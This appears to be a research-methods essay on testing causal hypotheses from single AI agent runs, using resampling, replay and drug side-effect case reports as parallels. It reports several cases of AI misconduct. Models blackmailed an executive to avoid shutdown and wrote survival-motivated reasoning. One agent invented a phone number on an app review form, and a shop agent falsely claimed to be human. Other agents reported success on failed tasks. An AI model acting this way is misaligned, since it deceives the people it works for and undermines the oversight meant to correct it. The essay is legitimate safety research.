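The manager's row is the most instructive. The drop in discounts no longer looks like a success once refunds and store credits are included, since these gave up the whole price of an item. The manager, Seymour Cash, turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of its manager. This seems reasonable based on process tracing within the run, but an experimenter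 could have tested it by suspending the manager in randomly chosen weeks.

The laser is probably the easiest change to credit with an improvement, at least for one product. Once Andon Labs could engrave logos on tungsten cubes itself, it became much easier to sell some of them at a profit. The link is direct, and comparing the cost of a cube before and after would show most of the effect. The newer model's effect on the shop's profits is harder to isolate because that model used the newer tools to follow the newer instructions.

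The customers also changed. Anthropic says that its employees were tiring of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if nothing else had changed. Anthropic then gave the project to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tried to exploit the setups from both phases. Using the same testers for both setups is a better comparison because it removes the difference between fresh customers and bored ones. But the setups still differ in several ways at once, and the post contains no figures from the newsroom.

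### Continuing many times from the same moment

Every design so far works around the fact that a person cannot relive the same week. With an agent, this is partly possible. An experimenter can save the state of a run, change one thing, let the agent continue, then return to the saved state and repeat. All the continuations start with the same notes and history, so carry-over and drift before that point cannot explain a difference between them.

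Dreadnode, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, distinguishes two versions of this in its documentation. Resampling only asks the model for its next reply again, while replay also restores the files and lets the agent continue with real tools.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed use of resampling in *Thought Branches*. They studied a scenario familiar from the debate about scheming, in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four open models, they collected 20 pieces of written reasoning that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in these pieces, they kept everything before it and had the model write the rest 100 times.

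Some of the reasoning contained sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader of a single log would naturally take these sentences to be the motive. Macar and colleagues compared the outcomes with and without such sentences. A model may express the same idea a few lines later, so they also kept resampling until the idea did not reappear, which took only about one to four attempts.

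Self-preservation sentences made almost no difference to what the models did. Macar and colleagues measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have identical probabilities, and found values of about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, that is roughly a shift from a 50% chance to a 52% to 54% chance. Sentences in which the model made a plan had a larger effect.

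This result is a reason for caution when reading motives from a log, but it has limits. With 100 continuations, the measured rate for one sentence can easily be off by ten percentage points, so an effect this small shows up only in an average over many sentences. Macar and colleagues also say that their method cannot examine the model's internals, where a concern for survival could be at work without appearing in the text.

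They also found that the source of the inserted text matters. Sentences they wrote themselves to discourage blackmail had effects near zero, as did sentences copied from other contexts. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point in another continuation reduced blackmail much more, in some cases to zero. Models seem to ignore or correct text that does not fit their own train of thought. An experimenter who adds "I could ask the team for the number" to an agent's reasoning might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the thought does not matter.

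Removing the rule about help from the app agent's instructions is less artificial, since instructions come from outside the agent anyway. Researchers at Anthropic used such edits in 2026 to explain puzzling behavior seen in real use, and measured the effect of each edit over 30 responses. To test whether the rule led the agent to make up the phone number, the experimenter would restore the run to just before the agent filled in the form, then run 30 continuations with the rule and 30 without it. If the agent made up a number in 27 of the continuations with the rule and 26 of those without it, the rule made little difference at that point.

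The rule could still have mattered earlier. In their version of the hint experiments, Macar and colleagues took the reasoning a model had written after a misleading hint and moved part of it into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The rule could likewise have shaped the app agent's plans and notes before it reached the form. To check, the experimenter would also need to remove the rule at the start and compare the two results.

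*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) draws a general distinction between a step's direct effect on the outcome and its total effect. The direct effect can be almost nothing while the total effect is large, because the step changed what the agent chose to do later.

### Finding the step that mattered

Researchers can also use resampling to search a run for its decisive step, but Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that redoing one step also redoes every step after it. Suppose a three-step run went wrong at step 2, where the agent makes the right choice half the time. Redoing step 2 corrects the outcome in half the continuations. Redoing step 1 does the same, even if step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent gets another chance at step 2. Redoing step 3 makes no difference. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which redoing still changes the outcome,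 which here is step 2. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

There also have to be many continuations. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file early on and later fixed the fault. In a continuation from the same point, it read the documentation instead and failed. The paper warns that this single pair of continuations cannot establish that reading the test file made the difference, just as running two models once each cannot establish which is better.

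*Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a search agent's results, continues the run from that point, and attributes any change in the agent's behavior solely to the missing document. This is right only if the agent would have repeated its original path with the full list, and language models often act differently when rerun on the same input.

The remedy is a control that goes through the same procedure with nothing changed. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use one to test whether a model can find the mistake in another agent's failed run and repair it by replacing a single action. They restore the state before that action and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with the original. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original, in percentage points. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points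 over 62 failed runs.

The way Canale and Soulis prepared their runs may be more useful to a reader who has only one run. To select those with a stable outcome from 143 recorded runs, they restored each run to the point just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and let the agent continue five times from its original choice. Of 65 runs that had succeeded, only 41 succeeded again in at least four of the five continuations. The agents used small models in a simulated office, so the proportion will differ elsewhere, but it shows how much one recorded success can depend on luck, even after the run is well under way.

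### When the restored state is not quite the same

A saved state can look complete when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had saved the files but not the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

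Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, met the same difficulty in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs unchanged. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were in the printed text, particularly login tokens with randomly chosen expiry times. On database changes and test results alone, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

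Whether such differences matter depends on the claim. If both groups of continuations start from the same restored copy, the comparison between them is fair even if the copy is imperfect. But the result applies to the copy, and extending it to the original run requires a check against that run. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the final grade never changed, but it included no model that could have reacted to an unexpected error.

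### When the world has moved on

An experimenter can restore a simulated office to an earlier state, but not the people and services outside the simulation. Shah leaves real tools with lasting side effects out of his method, and Canale and Soulis depend on an environment that exists entirely as data. Restoring the app agent's virtual Mac would not withdraw the app from the store or make Apple's reviewers forget it. If Claudius were restored to an earlier point, its customers would still remember what happened afterward, and a web search would return current pages.

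The phone number decision suits this kind of experiment because it took place at one form. An experimenter could build a copy of the form and stop each continuation before submission, so that nothing reached Apple. The ten-day wait for approval can't be copied this way because it also involved the reviewers' behavior.

The CRUX team published its logs, but outsiders face a further obstacle because logs usually contain the text of a run and not the machine it ran on. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, set out what independent investigators would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list includes complete transcripts or environments for reconstructing the events, and the ability to run the models involved.

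A team planning a long run can make such experiments much easier by saving the files, the full text sent to the model, and the state of the random-number generator before every action that reaches the outside world. It also needs to record the replies to those actions, so that later continuations can receive the same replies for as long as the agent makes the same requests.

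## Using one run to form hypotheses and choose the next test

Saved states and repeated runs are useful only to someone who already has a hypothesis worth testing, and that hypothesis often comes from a surprising run. Nobody designed the iPhone app project to study invented contact details. The idea that a penalty for asking might cause an agent to invent them came from the project's logs. If the researchers had recorded only whether Apple approved the app, they would have missed the invented details.

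Shapira and colleagues chose an open-ended method partly to find "unknown unknowns", meaning failures nobody had thought to look for.

### Why a run cannot test the hypothesis it suggested

A hypothesis made up to fit an event will fit it whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the fit is not a test. Suppose that, before the run, a researcher would have given a 25% chance to the claim that penalties for asking make agents invent data, and that the invented phone number is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Reading about the number should then raise the researcher's confidence to 50%. If the researcher then cites the number as confirmation and multiplies the odds by three again, confidence rises to 75% without any new evidence.

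A long log makes the problem worse because it contains more possible explanations. Suppose an investigator checks 20 circumstances that might explain the invented number, such as the length of the form or a recent rewrite of the agent's notes. If each independently has a 5% chance of standing out by coincidence, the chance that at least one does is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). In a fresh run, the investigator would check only the circumstance they had already named, which would have a 5% chance of standing out by coincidence.

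In principle, an event supports a hypothesis equally well whether someone thought of the hypothesis before or after it, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the timing. But applying the rule requires estimating how plausible the hypothesis was without the event, and people who have just thought of a neat explanation are bad at judging that. Testing the hypothesis on a new run makes this problem much less important.

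### Other episodes in the same run

Sometimes the new evidence is already in the log. A hypothesis from one hour of a run can be tested on the other hours if three things are true:

- The investigator wrote it down before reading those hours.
- It predicts something about them that would probably be different if it were false.
- The later episodes did not simply follow from the one that suggested it. An agent that copies an invented number from its notes into a second form has not invented it twice.

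The investigator also has to count every episode of the relevant kind, including those that don't fit.

Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, made more elaborate false claims about being a person each time it was challenged, so a reader might guess that it always defends what it has said. But when an employee questioned its discounts on another occasion, it conceded the point, which refutes that general claim. The episode is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Claudius defends its factual statements when people question them, because the employee was questioning a policy. Counting how often it did so across all the factual challenges that month would be a fair but partial test of the narrower claim.

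Other episodes in the run are less useful for explaining the phone number. The rule about asking for help was in force throughout, so the run doesn't show how the agent would have behaved without it. Episodes where other details were missing could show whether the agent usually invents what it lacks, but not whether the rule caused this.

However, the agent did ask for help with the lost login details. Invented details would not have worked there, so the hypothesis should probably cover only cases where an invented value lets the agent continue.

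### Heuristic cases, plausibility probes and deviant cases

Political scientists have names for these uses of a case. Harry Eckstein, whose crucial cases came up in connection with failed runs, also described two more modest kinds of study. In a heuristic case study, the researcher examines one case to find a general idea that might apply to others. A plausibility probe, which comes next, is a rough, low-effort check of whether the idea deserves a full test, much like a pilot study. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, treats the probe as a separate category from studies that generate hypotheses, studies that test them, and studies that aim only to understand the one case.

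Many case studies never produce a general idea. George and Bennett, in their book on case-study methods, recall that critics in 1955 described comparative politics as mostly descriptive single-country studies with little theory. Many published accounts of agent runs likewise contain a good story but no claim that another run could contradict.

A deviant case departs from an accepted pattern. Robert Michels had argued that organizations inevitably fall under the control of a few leaders. In the 1950s, Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union that had kept two competing parties and regular changes of leadership. They asked what made the printers different and found part of the answer in the trade's unusually close social life. A deviant case can refute a universal claim, but its main use is to point to a condition the claim left out.

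A run is deviant only in relation to some known pattern. The phone number looks more deviant beside *Agents of Chaos*, which used the same scaffold and, for two of its six agents, the same model. That paper found that its agents readily fell back on asking people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. If agents in this scaffold usually ask, something in the app run may have suppressed the habit, and the rule against avoidable requests is an obvious candidate. The comparison is rough, because those agents mostly asked what to do next rather than for a missing detail, and the paper's example is an agent on another model, but it still makes the hypothesis worth testing.

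### Flyvbjerg's defense of case studies

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies planning, thinks this division of labor undervalues the single case. His 2006 article, *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, lists as one misunderstanding the idea that case studies are mainly good for generating hypotheses and that other methods should test them. He argues that case studies can do both. A well-chosen case can refute a general claim, as Popper's argument implies, and Eckstein himself thought cases were most valuable at the testing stage.

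Flyvbjerg also rejects the charge that case studies tend to confirm what the researcher already believed. He writes that researchers who have studied a case in depth typically report that they had to revise their ideas because of what they found. Close reading has the advantage of prompting such revisions, and the CRUX team did find things in its logs that it had not expected. But these reports are weak evidence about bias, since researchers who interpreted a case to fit their views would not have noticed anything to report.

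His critics find the defense inconsistent. Grundrisse's blog post *Flyvbjerg and two types of hypotheses* points out that Flyvbjerg first denies that the study of human affairs can have predictive theories that hold across contexts, then says that one can often generalize from a single case. It also argues that in all his examples, generalizing amounts to refuting a hypothesis. TSElosophers (2019), a discussion group at the University of Turku, called his account inconsistent "and even misleading". The political scientist John Gerring takes a middle position in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good For?* (2004), describing a tradeoff in which case studies are stronger for exploring and larger comparisons are stronger for confirming.

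The disagreement matters less for agent runs than it seems to. Flyvbjerg is right that a single run can test a claim someone already held, as the C compiler run did. But nobody held the hypothesis about penalties before the phone number turned up, so his defense does not apply to it.

### How such hypotheses have fared in medicine

Doctors have long published single observations of suspected side effects, and some researchers have followed up on those reports.

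The most famous example is a letter by the Australian obstetrician William McBride, which *The Lancet* printed on 16 December 1961. He wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he had recently seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. In the letter, which UNSW Embryology reproduces, he gave no count of babies and presented a hypothesis for others to test by asking whether readers had seen similar cases.

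Others were already testing the suspected link between thalidomide and birth defects. Jan Vandenbroucke's *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect* (James Lind Library, 2003) describes how the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz identified the period of pregnancy with the greatest risk and compared the number of affected babies with the number expected. According to Sydney University Press, Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken the drug, and he presented this finding on 18 November. There were thousands of cases in West Germany and none in East Germany. *The clinical case report* notes that the company announced the drug's withdrawal on 2 December, two weeks before McBride's letter appeared.

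Being right about one striking observation does not remove the need to test the next. In 1981, McBride tried to show similar effects for Debendox, another drug for morning sickness. In 1993, a medical tribunal found that he had knowingly published false and misleading research.

Famous successes are a biased sample. Venning's *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (1982) examined a fairer one, the first reports of suspected reactions that four leading medical journals published in 1963, and checked what was known about them 18 years later. Of the 52 reports, 5 were planned studies and 47 were anecdotes.

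| Kind of anecdotal report | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reactions, local reactions, and known reactions to a new form or brand of the drug | 14 | Cause not in doubt |
| Other reactions, supported by giving the drug again, by known pharmacology, or by several cases of something very rare | 14 | Convincing when published |
| Other reactions without such support | 19 | 7 verified within 18 years, 12 not |

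Of the 47 anecdotes, 35 were right, but only 37% of the 19 that needed checking had passed. Venning concluded that up to two thirds of such unsupported reports might be false alarms and that regulators should not act on them alone. The first two rows include the anecdotes described as definitive in earlier sections.

The follow-up is often never done. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) examined 63 suspected reactions from five journals in 1997. By 2003, nobody had evaluated 52 of them (83%) in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Some warnings still reached doctors through standard drug references. Of the 48 drugs listed, one reference added the suspected reaction to the entries for 15 and another to the entries for 7, but in each reference only one of the added reactions had been confirmed.

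Computer searches for signals of adverse drug reactions have not helped much. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) examined 56 signals that researchers had found by searching large databases of reports. No later study had confirmed any of them, and one study had found no link. An analyst can run hundreds of comparisons with little effort and no prior hypothesis, so chance alone will produce some signals. Searching thousands of agent logs for odd patterns carries the same risk.

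Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, objected that Loke and his coauthors had judged case reports by the wrong standard. He argued that case reports should raise suspicions early and with few resources, and that a lack of follow-up is the fault of the people who should have done it. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, supports his first point, finding that the first alerts to 18 important reactions were almost always anecdotes. This is compatible with the low rate of confirmation, because most unsupported anecdotes may lead nowhere even though most important reactions begin as anecdotes.

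One of Venning's unverified cases was hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. More such reports arrived over the years, but he did not count them as verification, because hair loss is common with or without the pill. The invented phone number poses the same problem. Language models often make up details, so more reports of penalized agents inventing things would not show that the penalty was responsible. Only a comparison with unpenalized agents would help to show that.

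### From an observation to a testable statement

"Agents told that help requests count against them invent data more often" is a reasonable first version of the hypothesis, but it leaves out which agents it covers, what counts as invented data, and what "more often" is compared with. Four additions make it testable.

| What to state | For the phone number |
|---|---|
| The configuration | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, with the accounts and instructions from the app run and a team that answers questions |
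| The mechanism | The agent notices that a detail is missing, and the penalty makes a plausible invention more attractive than a question |
| Where it should and should not appear | It should appear when a form demands a detail that the team has not supplied and accepts any value. It should not appear when the penalty is absent, when the agent can find the detail in its files, or when the form checks the value, for instance by texting a code to the number |
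| What would refute it | Agents with the penalty invent the detail no more often than agents without it |

The third row, like the border in the thalidomide case, tests whether the effect is missing where the hypothesis predicts it should be. An explanation that makes this kind of prediction can fail in more ways, so correct predictions support it more strongly.

The statement also needs to define "invented detail", for example as any value that the agent presents to an outsider as real although nobody supplied it and the agent neither found nor calculated it. Without a definition, whoever reads the logs can decide case by case, probably in favor of the hypothesis.

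### The next test

The most direct test compares two versions of the instructions. Half the runs get the original text, which says that this is an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help count against the agent. The other half get the same text without the statement that such requests count against the agent. Both versions should mention the evaluation so that awareness of being tested cannot explain a difference between the groups. Agents in both groups should still know that they can ask for help.

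The number of runs depends on the size of the difference the experimenter wants to detect. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, the usual formula for the number of runs per group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 60% and 20%, this gives (1.358 + 0.531)² / 0.16, or about 22.3, so 23 runs in each group. A more cautious formula that corrects for small samples gives 28. Smaller differences require many more runs. Telling 60% from 40% takes about 97 per group, and telling 20% from 10% takes about 199.

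Forty-six runs of the whole app project would cost about $46,000, but the test can stop before the ten-day wait for Apple. The agent completed the review form within 45 minutes and for no more than $25, so 46 runs that stop at a copy of the form would cost about $1,150 in model fees. Someone would also have to build the copy.

A plausibility probe can come first. If the agent invents the number in 60% of runs with the penalty, the chance of seeing no inventions in five such runs is only about 1%. Five runs, which cost $125, are therefore enough to check whether the expected effect is roughly the right size. The main experiment should then use fresh runs, because the probe's results have already influenced the decision to continue.

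Some precautions take little effort. The experimenter should do the two kinds of run in random order, in case the model provider changes something during the week. The person who labels the logs should not know which instructions the agent received, and should record whether the agent asked, invented a value or left the field blank. The experimenter should also block access to the CRUX team's published write-up of the phone number, because an agent with a browser might read it.

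It helps to decide beforehand what different results would mean.

| Inventions with the penalty | Inventions without it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 23 | 5 of 23 | The penalty probably increases inventions (exact two-sided *p* about 0.016) |
| 9 of 23 | 9 of 23 | A 40-point effect is unlikely, but a difference of up to about 28 points either way remains possible |
| 5 of 23 | 14 of 23 | The penalty probably reduces inventions |
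| 0 of 23 | 0 of 23 | The rate is probably below about 12% even with the penalty, so the original run was unusual or the copy of the form differs in some way that matters |

The third row is a real possibility, given why Kapoor and colleagues used the framing. Any result would apply only to Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw. To draw a conclusion about agents in general, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with other models.

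### Acting before the test

Tests take time, and harm may occur before they are finished. A 1963 report suggested that contraceptive pills could cause heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and doctors did not generally accept it until 13 years after the report. An AI model may be out of service in much less time.

A rough rule is to act before testing if *qL* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the probability that the warning is right, *L* is the harm that acting now would prevent, and *C* is the loss that acting would cause. If *q* is 7/19, the share of unsupported drug reports that Venning found had been verified, acting is worthwhile when *L* is more than about 2.7 times *C*. Some of the unverified reports may also have been true, so the threshold may be lower.

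By this rule, the CRUX team was right to tell Apple's security team four weeks before publishing. The warning took a message and a short delay, and the possible harm was large because a spammer would need to do the setup only once to submit thousands of apps. The warning also relied only on the claim that an agent can get an app approved, which one run can prove. To justify banning all apps submitted by agents, Apple would have needed to know how often such apps are harmful, which the run couldn't show.

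The easiest precautions often work whichever explanation is right. Before anyone runs the 46 tests, someone using the same agent can add a contact number to its files and review the form before submission. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend having a second agent watch the first and report anomalies during the run.

How long such a fix will last depends on whether the failure is what Shapira and colleagues call contingent or fundamental. Contingent failures come from something engineers can repair, such as a missing tool or a bug, while fundamental ones would persist after the repair because they come from the way these systems work. In one of their cases, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, and did not properly check that the secret was gone. Disabling the client looks contingent, because a delete tool might have prevented it.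 The failure to check may be fundamental, since agents in several other cases also reported success when the task had failed.

One run seldom shows whether a failure is fundamental or can be repaired, so the next test is to make the repair and try again. Shapira and colleagues did this in a small way when they upgraded OpenClaw partway through their study. Until someone has run such a test, it makes sense to treat a failure as fundamental if the damage would be permanent, and to withhold the access that made it possible. For example, an agent might invent a phone number while filling in a form. If rewriting one sentence of its instructions stops this, the team can keep the new wording. If the agent still invents numbers, the check has to be outside the agent, either in the form or by a person who reads it.
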